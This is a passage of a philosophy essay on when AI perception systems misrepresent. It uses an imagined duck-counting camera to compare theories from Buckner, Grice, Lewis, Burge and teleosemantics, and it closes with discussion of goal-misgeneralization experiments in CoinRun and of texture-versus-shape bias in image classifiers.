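The natural reply is that content is relative to a use. The written word "gift" means a present in English and poison in German, and we don't have to decide what it means apart from a language. Likewise, R means "duck" in the warden's use and "decoy" in the firm's, so whether a given firing is an error depends on whose use we mean. This is consistent and suits an instrument well, but it means giving up the idea that the camera represents the lake in one way, which is either right or wrong.

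Joint projects are harder for these theories because the designers, deployers and users mentioned in the definition of a deployment function may disagree. The designer may have meant the camera to count ducks, the company that installed it may have meant it to count waterfowl in general, and the clerk who reads the totals may have meant it to count whatever her manager asked about. A chapter in *Doing Things with Things* points out that design, making and use are social activities, so a theory based on intentions needs an account of collective intentions. The chapter sets this problem aside because its question is whether designers' intentions, individual or collective, are enough to establish a function. For the duck counter the problem is often manageable, since a contract or specification can state what the parties agreed to count. If they have not agreed, the counter may have several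 functions and there may be no way to combine them.

Even a single user's intention can leave some cases undecided. Dennett imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. If they meet acetylene, a related gas, and call it "glug", nothing in their past settles whether they are mistaken. Similarly, an engineer who wanted to count "ducks" may never have considered whether to include a hybrid of a duck and another bird. If R gets its content from her intention, that content can be no more definite than the intention was.

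### Whose content is it?

On all of these views, people supply at least part of R's content. Someone who asked whether the camera itself had made a mistake may feel that the question has become one about its owner.

Dennett would say that all content is at least as borrowed as this, but that reply depends on counting natural selection as something content can be borrowed from. A better reply is that R's content is not just whatever people say it is. The Romans chose what their concrete was for, but they didn't choose which minerals made it last, and scientists had to discover that centuries later. Similarly, the engineer decides that the camera is to count ducks, but that R, rather than some other state, contributes by indicating them is a fact about the network that has to be discovered.

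This is enough for someone who wants to describe and repair AI systems, but it won't help to explain content in general, because it assumes that designers and users already have thoughts about ducks. Fodor's complaint about the teacher applies in full, but only to someone who hopes to explain human thought in the same way. *Doing without etiological functions* limits its proposal to AI.

Some artifacts may depend less on people to set the standard for error. *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* discusses a device with mechanisms that compensate for disturbances and so keep its states tied to the same thing. The designers decided what would count as an incorrect state, but the mechanisms also imply a standard, since we can tell from what they work to preserve whether the device is broken or has been fooled. The duck counter has no such mechanism, so nothing in the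 camera corrects the total after R fires at a decoy.

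## Theories that tie error to the system's own ability to correct itself

The duck counter would keep counting decoys as long as it was running. A birdwatcher can also mistake a decoy for a duck, but if she keeps watching, she will probably notice that it never dives or preens, and then stop counting it. Some philosophers think this difference decides whether there was an error at all. They hold that a system's state can be wrong about ducks only if the system can, at least sometimes, find out that no duck was there.

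In a 1990 passage that Buckner quotes, Fodor made a similar comparison between Macbeth and frogs. Macbeth sometimes flinches at something that just looks like a dagger, but he usually flinches only at daggers, and he can recover when he is wrong. Frogs can't tell flies from pellets at all, so they would keep snapping at pellets forever. Fodor did not take the idea much further, but others have built theories on it.

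### Error for the system itself

In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, Mark Bickhard (1993) distinguishes what a state means to an observer from what it means to the system that has it. A biologist who notices that activity in a frog's brain correlates with certain patterns of light can treat the activity as a code for light. But the frog knows nothing about this correlation, so Bickhard argues that the activity is a code only for the biologist. Bickhard makes the same argument about computer symbols whose meanings a programmer has stipulated.

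Bickhard's own theory starts from action. An animal has to choose what to do next, so it needs internal indications of what is possible, for example that a flick of the tongue here will lead to eating. Such an indication can be false, and if the animal acts on it and the action fails, the animal itself can detect the failure. In a later overview, *Interactivism*, Bickhard argues that every theory of representation must allow for errors that the system can detect, because animals do learn from their errors. He thinks that theories based on selection can't do this, because no organism has access to its evolutionary history and so none could compare what its states are supposed to represent with what is there.

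This objection sets the requirement for detecting an error too high. To discover that a pellet was not food, the frog would need only another state, such as a taste, that conflicted with the first. It would not need to know why its ancestors had either state. A theory based on history can therefore allow for detectable errors, even though it does not require errors to be detectable.

In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski connect error with learning. In one example, Alice waits for a bus, not knowing that it was cancelled the day before. Her waiting is not irrational, because she falsely believes that the bus will come. To learn from such failures, an agent must be able to make its representations more accurate. Bielecka and Miłkowski distinguish this ability from simple negative feedback, which may adjust a control system without being sensitive to whether its model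 of the world is accurate. A system is sensitive to this if it checks its model against several sources of feedback. Their earlier chapter, *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, calls such checking a test of coherence and argues that it lets a representation's truth or falsity affect what the system does.

### Where learning is heading

Buckner agrees that detection matters but also requires the system to revise its representations. He thinks that theories like Dretske's, which base content on a past learning period, cannot combine definite content with a realistic amount of error. His own theory bases content on how future learning would change a state. If a state currently responds to certain features in a certain environment, its content is whatever property it would probably come to indicate better in that environment if properly functioning error-correction learning revised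 it at all. A state that now responds to outlines can therefore mean "duck", provided that learning would tend to make it a better sign of ducks.

To show how a system could learn in this way without a teacher, Buckner uses Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The model is a *predictive autoencoder*, a network that learns to predict its own input:

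1. It receives features that other parts of the brain have already processed, such as sounds, textures and movements.
2. It compresses them into a middle layer that has fewer units than there are features.
3. From the middle layer, it predicts the next state of the same stream of features.
4. It measures the difference between the prediction and what arrives, and adjusts its connections to reduce that difference in future.

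Because the middle layer is small, the network can't store every pattern separately. It has to merge patterns that lead to the same outcomes and keep apart those that lead to different ones. Buckner illustrates this separation with William James, who at first could barely tell claret from Burgundy. With practice at predicting which label was on the bottle, he came to notice the slight differences in taste between the two wines.

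Over time, the network's states settle on clusters of features that regularly occur together. Buckner compares these stable points to basins, because once a state is close enough to one, further learning tends to draw it in. In an animal's surroundings, the clusters usually correspond to natural kinds. For example, an animal that recognises a duck can predict quacking, feathers and diving, but it can predict much less from a duck-like outline alone.

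A state can have its content long before learning is complete. When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she said, "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been able to distinguish tigers from cats, so her past behaviour could not show that her concept excluded tigers. Buckner says the concept still meant "cat", because she was likely to learn the difference. He allows that a child's concept might instead be on its way to meaning "tiger", or might lie midway between the two and later split. The right answer depends on how learning would be most likely to change the concept.

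He applies the theory only to what he calls Tier 3 content. Natural selection may supply simpler Tier 1 content, and basic conditioning Tier 2 content. In his view, frogs that never adjust to pellets lack Tier 3 content, so their brain state does not mean "fly" in that sense.

### The plastic duck

Buckner imagines a system of this kind looking at a plastic decoy. The decoy activates its duck representation, and the system predicts quacking and feathers because of what it has already learned. When these don't appear, the result is a prediction error. Without being told that the object was plastic, the system may then give more weight to quacking and less to the features that decoys share with ducks.

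Buckner uses the example to answer a charge of circularity. If a state's content depends on how the system corrects its errors, and an error is a failure to match that content, neither seems to explain the other. Buckner replies that the system compares its predictions about simple features, such as quacking, with the features it detects, and never compares its state with the state's final content. This removes the circle but assumes that the system already has the simpler contents, so the theory still needs an account of Tiers 1 and 2. Prediction error and misrepresentation can also occur separately. The prediction of quacking fails when the system correctly represents a sleeping duck as a duck, and it might succeed when the system mistakes a decoy with a loudspeaker inside for a duck. Buckner can accept such cases if prediction errors are only evidence of misrepresentation, as he sometimes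 says.

Another objection is that future revisions would have to affect the present, which would be backward causation. Buckner replies that each error signal depends only on current predictions and current input, which seems to answer the objection. A glass is fragile now even if nobody ever drops it, and a state can likewise have a tendency to develop in a certain direction without the end of that development causing anything. Bickhard might object that a system has no more access to the end of its learning than to its evolutionary past, but the system doesn't need that access to detect that an expected quack is missing.

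The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer, because if content depends on where learning leads, any change the system makes might seem correct by definition. Buckner points out that a particular change can be mistaken, since content depends on where the changes would eventually settle. A bad change produces more prediction errors, so learning tends to undo it.

But where they settle depends on the surroundings. Imagine a learning version of the duck counter that can hear as well as see. At the first lake, every duck quacked soon after R fired and the driftwood never did, so the counter learned to predict a quack with a probability of about 0.99. On the new lake, only the 20 ducks quack. A common measure of error is the average squared difference between the prediction and what happens, which is now

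0.2 × (1 − 0.99)² + 0.8 × 0.99² ≈ 0.78

The counter could lower its prediction to 0.2 and leave R as it is, which reduces the error to 0.16. Or it could make R sensitive to the shine of plastic, so that R fires only at ducks and the error falls to 0. If the counter can detect the shine, learning will probably end with this second change, and R has the content "duck" on Buckner's theory. If nothing in the images distinguishes ducks from decoys, the error will stay at 0.16, and R will have meant something like "duck-shaped thing". Buckner accepts such results because he thinks scientists should not ascribe contents that exceed even an agent's future ability to discriminate.

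A lake with no ducks is a bigger problem for him. Learning would presumably turn R into a good sign of decoys. Since the definition refers to the present environment, R would mean "decoy" as soon as the engineer set up the camera. R would then be right every time, even though every prediction of a quack would fail. The definition also requires learning to be "properly functioning". If only evolution or a designer can determine what counts as proper functioning, the theory depends on history or purposes after all.

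### Three duck counters

These theories give different verdicts depending on what happens after R fires at a decoy. Three versions of the counter at the new lake show how:

| Duck counter | What detects the mistake | What changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | Nothing in the camera | Nothing |
| Monthly retraining | A warden who checks the images | What triggers R |
| Second sensor | A heat sensor in the camera | The day's total |

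The frozen counter is the original counter. In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) discuss a similar network that judges age from faces and may have learned to respond to wrinkles. If someone paints wrinkles on a young face, the network classifies the face as old. They deny that this is a mistake from the network's own perspective, because the wrinkles are there and its response rests on no other assumption that could be false. By the same reasoning, all 80 of the counter's firings at decoys correctly indicate an outline.

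Buckner's definition is conditional, but the condition has to concern abilities that the system already has. He denies ambitious content to agents that are constitutionally unable to improve, and almost any network could improve if someone attached a learning procedure to it. So the frozen counter's R doesn't mean "duck" just because it would come to indicate ducks better if an engineer turned learning back on. On Buckner's theory, then, freezing a learning counter can remove a content that it had before, even if R continues to fire at the same objects.

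### Correction by other people

The second counter does improve, because each month a warden marks the decoys in its images and the engineer retrains the network on the marked images. If we look only at how R changes, it is getting closer to indicating ducks. But Buckner excludes supervised learning, in which an outside source supplies the right answers, because that source would be doing the correcting that the theory is supposed to explain. The warden can correct R only because she can already think about ducks.

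This exclusion is hard to apply consistently to his own examples. His daughter will probably learn about tigers because somebody tells her, and James learned from labels that other people had put on the bottles. James could read the labels and try to predict them, whereas the warden's labels affect the camera only by changing its weights, but this difference is small. If the warden held up a sign saying "decoy" in front of the lens, and the network's task were to predict the next frame, her correction would reach the network as ordinary input. It is hard to believe that R's content depends on which way she delivers the correction.

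Who finds the mismatch seems more important. If the engineer replaced the warden with a heat sensor and a program that retrained the network automatically, the camera would be correcting itself, even if it did so only once a month, because Buckner sets no limit on how long a revision may take. But as long as the warden does the checking, the self-correcting system consists of her and the camera together. The retraining can still give R a selected function, and so make its responses to decoys errors on a theory like Millikan's, but it doesn't show that the camera can recognise them as errors.

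### Correction on the spot

The third counter points a heat sensor at whatever triggers R. If the object is cold, the counter subtracts one from the total. On the new lake it adds 100 and subtracts 80, for a correct total of 20, but its weights never change.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya simulated a more elaborate circuit of this kind. Its "salt" unit becomes active when the input includes looking at something white. If the input then includes tasting but not saltiness, an error unit becomes active and suppresses the "salt" unit, so the circuit withdraws a hypothesis without learning anything. They hold that this ability to prove an assumption false allows a system to misrepresent from its own point of view. Buckner reads Bielecka and Miłkowski as also requiring only that an agent can detect its error. He thinks the agent must also tend to avoid the error in future, a requirement this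 counter fails because its R will fire at the same 80 decoys again.

The weaker requirement seems more plausible here. Suppose a birdwatcher with a brain injury can no longer form lasting memories. She takes a decoy for a duck, walks closer, sees the plastic and says that she was wrong. She may make the same mistake the next day, but it would be strange to deny that she had wrongly thought the decoy was a duck.

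However, the camera is less like the birdwatcher than it may seem. A sceptic can describe it as a detector of warm outlines, in which R correctly registers an outline and the heat sensor correctly registers no warmth. If the engineer made the camera wait for both results before adding to the total, it would reach the same total without withdrawing anything. Either design would count a heated decoy, and more sensors would only add to the list of cues.

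An experiment with ravens suggests what evidence would count against the sceptic. Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner (2016) taught ravens to look through a peephole and steal food that they had seen an experimenter hide. Later, each raven hid food beside a covered window with an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. The raven hiding food behaved as it did when another raven was watching, although it could see no other raven and had never hidden food near an open peephole. Buckner concludes that ravens represent seeing, not just the direction of a visible gaze, though some sceptics are unconvinced. The ravens were not limited to a fixed list of cues. If a camera likewise found new ways to check for ducks, there would be a stronger case that it represents ducks.

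In an example from Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, you wake at night and see a sinister figure in the corner, but when you turn on the light it is only a pile of clothes on a chair. On the theory of the brain that they discuss, the hypothesis that someone is there leads to predictions that fail, and a new hypothesis replaces it. Pain and Mann argue that the error signals represent how inaccurate a prediction was. If so, a system with such signals has states about its own mistakes, which comes closer to meeting Bickhard's demand that the system itself be able to detect its errors.

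Replacing a hypothesis doesn't change what will trigger it next time. But suppose that the third camera keeps a record of withdrawn counts and, after several of them, stops R from firing at shiny objects until someone restarts the camera. According to Buckner, a revision occurs when a detected prediction error changes the influence of the features that a representation responds to. He doesn't say the change has to be permanent, so this adjustment should count even if R starts over each morning. Many networks in use have fixed weights but respond differently depending on what came earlier in a session, so fixed weights alone don't show that a system can't correct itself.

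### Errors that nobody could correct

Buckner's view of endless mistakes is "fool me indefinitely, shame on my contents". But Mendelovici (2016) argues that a theory of content must allow for *reliable misrepresentation*, or getting things wrong in the same way all the time. If she is right, a system that never stops responding to decoys may still be wrong about them.

Buckner can accept that some errors are never corrected. Birdwatchers who are never allowed near a lake full of convincing decoys might mistake them for real birds all their lives, but they could correct the mistake if someone let them look more closely. His theory excludes only errors that the system could not correct even with good evidence.

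Visual illusions seem to provide errors of that kind. Two lines of the same length can go on looking unequal to someone who has measured them and corrected her belief. *Error detection is not necessary for representation* uses illusions to argue that a system can represent without being able to detect its errors. This is a serious problem for Bickhard, who requires error detection for all representation. Buckner can avoid the problem, because he ascribes Tier 3 content to whole agents and can assign the persistent visual state to a lower tier. But if that lower-tier state is false, a state can misrepresent even though the mechanism that produces it cannot correct it. The frozen counter's inability to recover would then show that it lacks Tier 3 content, but not that its 80 responses to decoys were correct.

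## When a correct response counts as perceiving the object

If a decoy sets off R while a real duck sleeps behind it in the reeds, the count is right, but it would be odd to say the camera detected the duck.

Philosophers of perception call the human version of this *veridical hallucination*. A person's experience matches what is in front of her, but only by accident, so she isn't seeing it.

### Grice's clock and pillar

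Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, asks what it takes for a man to see a clock on a shelf. It can seem to him that a clock is there, and one can be there, without his seeing it. An expert might be producing the impression by stimulating the man's brain, and could have done so with the shelf empty. If the impression stays the same after someone takes the clock away, the man wasn't seeing the clock.

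In another of Grice's examples, a man seems to see a pillar ahead of him, and there is a pillar in exactly that place. But a mirror in front of it reflects a similar pillar that stands elsewhere. The man sees the reflected pillar and not the one behind the mirror, and the natural explanation is that only the reflected pillar affected how things looked to him. In the duck counter's case, the decoy corresponds to the reflected pillar, because light from the decoy set off R and the duck made no difference.

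However, people don't see everything that causes their experiences. The sun helps cause most of what they see by day, but they usually don't see the sun. H. H. Price suggested that a perceived object differs from the sun because changing the object would alter only some of the perceiver's impressions. Grice replied that on a dark night, a separate torch might light each of several objects. Tampering with one torch would alter only one impression, but people could see the lit object without seeing the torch. He preferred to explain the right kind of causal connection through examples, such as someone looking at a hand in good light, and to let specialists fill in the details. *Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing* instead defines seeing as accurate experience of outside things that results from looking, which is something the perceiver does. A fixed camera doesn't look in this sense, since the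 engineer chose where to point it.

### Lewis's test

Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, argues that seeing requires no particular causal route. A blind woman might have a prosthetic eye, in which a small television camera sends signals through a computer to electrodes in her brain. If it gave her experiences that matched the scene in front of her, she would see, even though no light reached a retina.

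He contrasts this with a device not much simpler than the duck counter. A blind man has electrodes in his brain that give him the experience of a certain landscape whenever a light meter on his head registers enough light. By chance, he is facing such a landscape, and it is bright enough to switch the electrodes on. The landscape causes a matching experience, but he doesn't see the landscape, because any other bright scene would have given him the same experience.

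What matters for Lewis is how the experience would have varied with the scene. A person sees if there is a large class of possible scenes, divided into many subclasses, such that:

1. any scene in the class would cause an experience that closely matches it; and
2. scenes from different subclasses would cause different experiences.

To apply this to the camera, we have to let R stand in for the experience, and Lewis left open whether a substitute would be enough. R is either on or off, so it can sort scenes into at most two subclasses. By this test, the counter doesn't clearly see a duck even when it is in plain view. But the conditions can be met to different degrees, and Lewis expected borderline cases such as rudimentary prosthetic vision. A counter that also reported each outline's position and size would come closer to seeing.

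This test doesn't depend on how often the system succeeds. Lewis imagines a prosthetic eye with a loose wire that only occasionally touches its contact. The wearer sees whenever the wire touches, however rarely that happens. So the 80 times decoys triggered the camera on the new lake don't show that it failed to detect the 20 ducks in plain view.

Lewis analysed seeing in general and set aside what it takes to see a particular thing. A natural extension is to ask what R would have done without the duck. If the duck was in plain view, the camera detected it, because R would have stayed off in its absence. The camera did not detect a duck asleep in the reeds, since R would have fired anyway.

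This simple extension fails if the decoy itself hides the duck. Suppose the duck is awake and side-on to the camera. If either the duck or the decoy were removed, R would still fire in response to the other. R's firing therefore depends on neither of them alone, even though light from the decoy set it off.

Lewis discusses a case with a similar backup cause. A man's eyes work normally, but a censor stands ready to give him the same experience if the scene changes. Lewis accepts that the scene causes the experience but denies that the man sees, because he cannot discriminate anything by sight. *Censored Vision*, a reply to Lewis's example, separates the visual mechanism from outside interference with it. The case for perception is stronger for the camera than for the censored man, since R would have stayed off over empty water. It seems best to say that the camera detected the decoy, but reaching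 that verdict requires tracing the actual causal route, as Grice did, as well as comparing alternatives.

### Perceiving and registering

Tyler Burge's *Perception* (2022) treats perception as the most primitive kind of representational mind. Burge denies that a state is a perception of something merely because it responds reliably to that thing. For example, an eye registers the image on its retina, but nobody perceives that image.

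The difference lies in *perceptual constancies*, like the one that stops a friend from seeming to shrink as she walks away. When you walk around a square table, each image on your retina could have come from a table of a different shape, but you go on seeing one square table. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, summarise Burge's account of how this works:

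1. The stimulation at any moment is compatible with many causes.
2. Automatic processes in the visual system favour some of these causes over others. They rely on regularities in the perceiver's surroundings, where few tables change shape as people walk past.
3. The result is a state that represents one cause, such as a square surface. It is accurate if such a surface is there and inaccurate if not.

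The perceiver doesn't reason through these steps and need not be conscious of them. Burge holds that constancies are necessary and sufficient for perceptual representation. Schulte used constancies to choose between near and distant contents, whereas Burge uses them to decide whether a sensory state has accuracy conditions at all.

Burge and Burge (2022), in *Shape, perspective, and what is and is not perceived*, cite figures that show how well human shape constancy works. Jorge Morales, Axel Bax and Chaz Firestone asked people to tell an ellipse that faced them from a circle. People were right 98.5 per cent of the time when the circle also faced them, and 94.6 per cent of the time when the experimenters tilted it so that both shapes cast images with the same proportions. (Both figures exclude responses that the experimenters filtered out.) People were also slower with the tilted circle.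 Morales and his colleagues concluded that people perceive an object's "perspectival shape", roughly its silhouette from where they stand, as well as its real shape. Burge and Burge reply that the experiments didn't control for other cues, such as shading and visible edges, and that vision science has no need for a perceived silhouette.

This matters for the duck counter because R responds to a silhouette. R fires at the silhouette from many distances but stops when the duck turns its back, although the duck's body has kept its shape. R also doesn't distinguish real sizes. A duck 50 centimetres long at 20 metres and a toy 10 centimetres long at 4 metres both take up about 1.4 degrees of the camera's view, and R fires at both. So by Burge's standard, R probably registers outlines without perceiving anything. If so, its response to a decoy is neither accurate nor inaccurate. On Neander's account,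 by contrast, R correctly represents an outline.

A camera that estimated distance and recognised a duck's shape from every side would come closer to Burge's standard, but it might still not be in error about decoys. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), Burge requires that perceivers be able to discriminate what they perceptually represent. If the camera couldn't tell a life-size decoy from a duck, this requirement would favour the view that it represents a duck's shape and size, which a good decoy also has.

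Adams and Maher doubt that constancies are sufficient. They argue that if a simple sensory response doesn't represent anything, a response that stays the same through more varied stimulation isn't different enough to do so either. An engineer can make a camera correct for distance with one line of code that multiplies an angle by a measured distance, and that line hardly seems enough to turn registration into perception. Burge could answer that the code doesn't solve the problem constancies solve, because the image is no longer ambiguous about size once the camera has measured the distance.

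### Accuracy and success

Burge also holds that accuracy is a different standard from biological success. In the interview he describes the job of perceptual states as "to get something right, not to get something done". A state that detects predators helps an animal survive only by starting its escape, so he thinks that must be the state's biological function. A fast system that is often wrong can also serve an animal better than a slow one that is usually right. Burge concludes that teleosemantics, which explains accuracy through function, uses the wrong standard.

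Training can produce the same gap. Suppose the engineer decides that missing a duck is ten times as bad as counting something else as one. The counter then does best by reporting a duck whenever the probability of one is above 1/11, or about 0.09. If a false report counts as a loss of 1 and a shape in the mist has a 0.2 probability of being a duck, the expected loss is 0.8 for reporting it and 2 for ignoring it. The counter should report such shapes, although four in five of these reports will be false.

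Teleosemantics has two possible replies. Graham, in *The Function of Perception*, grants that accuracy doesn't further survival in itself, but argues that human vision helps people survive by being accurate, and so has accuracy as a function. As Graham reconstructs it, Burge's argument assumes that something can be a biological function only if it furthers fitness in itself. That assumption seems too strong, since pumping blood also helps an animal only through its further effects. Graham's reply works for systems that succeed by being accurate, but it doesn't help with the shapes in the mist, where the counter does well by being wrong most of the time.

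The other reply distinguishes the two standards within teleosemantics. In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) take up John Haugeland's distinction between "functioning properly" as an information carrier and "getting things right". They defend Millikan's theory, calling the producer the sender and the consumer the receiver. On this theory, a signal is true if it corresponds to what it is supposed to correspond to, however the sender came to produce it. A signal sent by accident may therefore still be true, and the theory can then explain the receiver's success as accidental because the usual conditions for success were missing.

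This fits the hidden duck well. If R means that there is a duck in view of the camera or just behind something in view, its firing is true, but the count is right only by luck. The theory can therefore agree with Grice that the camera didn't detect the duck and still treat R's content as true. It can also handle the shapes in the mist, because R, like a beaver's splash, can keep its meaning even when most of its firings are false alarms.

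Mann and Pain complain that Burge never says what accuracy requires beyond this. Constancies, an obvious candidate, help to identify which states can be accurate but don't explain what makes a state accurate.

Haugeland argued that biological function falls short of getting things right. He imagined birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. They also avoid butterflies with a rare pattern of red and green stripes, though these are generally edible. He said the species can't be wrong about the stripes, because this is how its detector normally works. Mann and Pain reply that the further commitments he requires for objective truth may themselves rest on functions. On Millikan's theory, which offers a more direct reply, the state means "poisonous" because avoiding butterflies helped the birds' ancestors when the butterflies were poisonous. The state is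 therefore false of the edible striped ones, even if every bird in the species makes the mistake.

### Picking something out and saying what it is

Whether R is right about the hidden duck also depends on whether its content concerns a particular thing. A person who says "that is a duck" picks something out and attributes a kind to it. Brown (2025), in *From immediate perception to perceptual belief*, gives "that is a bottle" as an example of such a perceptual demonstrative. On Burge's account, perceptual states have a similar structure, since they relate to particular things and attribute properties to them.

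If R does mean something about ducks, it might have a content like "that is a duck" or one like "there is a duck here". The two come apart in several cases:

| What sets off R | What R responds to | "That is a duck" | "There is a duck here" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duck in plain view | The duck | True | True |
| A decoy, with no duck about | The decoy | False | False |
| A decoy, with a duck in the reeds | The decoy | False | True |
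| A short circuit over empty water | Nothing on the lake | Picks nothing out | False |
| A short circuit while a duck dives | Nothing on the lake | Picks nothing out | True |

On the first reading, the lucky count in the third row is an ordinary error because R classified the decoy as a duck, while on the second reading R is right by accident.

In a review of Burge, Wolfgang Schwarz questions whether we should expect the first kind of content even in a frog. Suppose somebody secretly swapped the fly in front of the frog for an identical-looking one. Schwarz sees good reasons to say that the content of the frog's visual state would not change, if the aim is a systematic psychology, and he complains that Burge simply stipulates that it would. There is even less reason to choose the first reading for the duck counter, since it does nothing with a particular object except add one to a total.

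It is more reasonable to call R's response to the decoy a mistake about something than its response to the short circuit. With the decoy, R misclassifies a real object on the water, and someone could correct the error by reclassifying that object, as in "no, that one is plastic". If a short circuit sets off R over empty water, there is nothing to reclassify, and the only correction is to withdraw the report. On the second reading, R's content is still false in that case. On the first, R fails to pick anything out and so has no complete content that could be false, which means its error is better described as a "misfire" than as a "misrepresentation".

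Disjunctivists would separate the cases further. They hold that seeing a bar stool and having an indistinguishable hallucination of one are different mental states, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disjunctivism* explains. Someone who applied this view to cameras would have to count R's firing at a duck and its firing because of a short circuit as different states, even if the activation was identical.

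### Labels for whole images

Many image classifiers give a single label to a whole picture and don't indicate where anything is. If such a network labels a picture of two clearly visible ducks "duck", the label stays the same when either duck is removed or the two change places. Nothing in the label connects it with one duck more than the other, so it seems to mean "there is a duck in this picture". The network's internal states may still carry information about where each duck is.

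One could answer that the label is about a particular thing, the picture. "Duck" is then a false attribution even when the picture is blank, because the picture exists and contains no duck. The network would fail to pick anything out only if there were no picture, as when a model describes an image that nobody attached.

A system that follows objects through a video has a better claim to pick out things on the lake than the whole-picture classifier does because, unlike the classifier, it can be wrong about which object it is following. Suppose it gives a duck the number 7 and keeps that number when the duck swims behind a log and comes out again. If a different duck comes out and the system still calls it number 7, it has mistaken one duck for another.

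Recent work on AI sets different standards for machine perception. The framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes perception as what allows a system to observe its environment and respond to it. The duck counter would meet that description. The framework divides visual perception into low-level abilities, such as detecting colour and contrast, and high-level ones that interpret what a scene means, and it describes the border between them as fuzzy. Burge's distinction is different, because for him keeping track of an object's colour as the light changes counts as perception even if the perceiver interprets nothing further.

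*Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) comes closer to Burge's condition. It tests whether models that take both images and text show constancy of colour, size and shape. Correct answers are good evidence of constancy only if the model couldn't have reached them another way. A model that calls a tilted plate round might have corrected for the tilt, or might only have learned that plates are usually round. An oval plate, tilted so that its image is a circle, would help to separate these explanations. A model with shape constancy should call that plate oval if the picture contains enough cues to the tilt.

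## What trained systems respond to when cue and object are separated

The duck counter's cue was stipulated, but researchers have to discover a real network's cue, usually by separating two things that went together in training and seeing which one the network follows. This can show that the network followed the cue, but not that it was wrong to do so, because proponents of every theory of content agree that a decoy sets off R. The experiments matter to the dispute because theories of content depend on further facts, such as what training rewarded and which other cues the network could have used.

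### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it earns more reward. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. During training, the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

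An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. Even this small advantage may only mean that the agent was better than the baseline at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent fails at the task when it runs past the coin, but it need not represent anything falsely. A state that makes the character move right may have no content about coins. The *critic*, the part of the system that estimates how much reward is coming, is a better candidate for error than the *actor*, which chooses the moves. Langosco and colleagues found that across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. Training had adjusted these estimates to match the rewards that followed. If this training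 gave the estimates the function of indicating reward, a high estimate at a wall without a coin is false. But if their content is whatever they respond to, the same estimate correctly indicates a wall.

The actor and the critic had also learned different cues. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor seems to have learned to go right, and the critic to assign high value to the wall. So the agent as a whole may not have learned a single cue for the coin.

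A few exceptions in training made a large difference to the agent. It pursued the coin much more reliably when the coin's position was random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The duck counter also had exceptions, in 1.5 per cent of its images, but it had no better cue than the outline, whereas the agent had always been able to see the coin.

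Going right and getting the coin always earned the same rewards, just as all the small, dark, moving things in Fodor's pond are flies. Someone who thinks the agent's function was to get the coin can reply that the game's program rewarded the agent for getting coins, not for reaching walls.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments shows that a network can have a clear preference that training did not select. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Training had rewarded colour and shape equally, so the preference must have come from how the network was built and how it learns. If the content of the network's target depends on its responses, the target was "yellow thing" and choosing the gem was correct. But if it depends on what training rewarded, the target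 was "yellow line" and choosing either object was a mistake.

*CoinRun* also describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had moved. Unlike the standard agent, it would go back for a coin. On Buckner's forward-looking theory, its ability to learn gives it a better claim to represent coins. But it received no information about rewards in those levels, so its going back must have depended on its earlier training and on the design of the learning algorithm.

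### Texture and shape

Many cues are properties of the object itself, such as its texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) tested networks trained to classify objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One test image had the shape of a cat and the texture of elephant skin. A standard network, ResNet-50, classified it as an Indian elephant, with a score of 63.9 per cent. People usually classify such images by shape. The paper concluded that these networks are strongly biased towards texture, although the same network learned to rely on shape when it was trained on stylised versions of the photographs.

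This became the accepted view, but *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the test was unfair. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it to detect, and it included colours and pieces of outline. The human participants had answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

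Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of cue at a time. They smoothed away texture, or cut each image into squares and shuffled them. Shuffling large squares disrupts an object's overall shape, while shuffling small ones also disrupts the shapes of its parts. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each kind of observer kept.

| Observer | Texture smoothed | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
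|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 95% | 96% | 76% |

This evidence suggests that the older network depended mainly on local shape, but the test has its own weaknesses. The researchers chose most of the images because a ResNet-50 had classified them confidently, and shuffling the squares creates new edges that may confuse a network for other reasons. The two experiments also measure different things, since a network could follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still perform well when the texture is gone.

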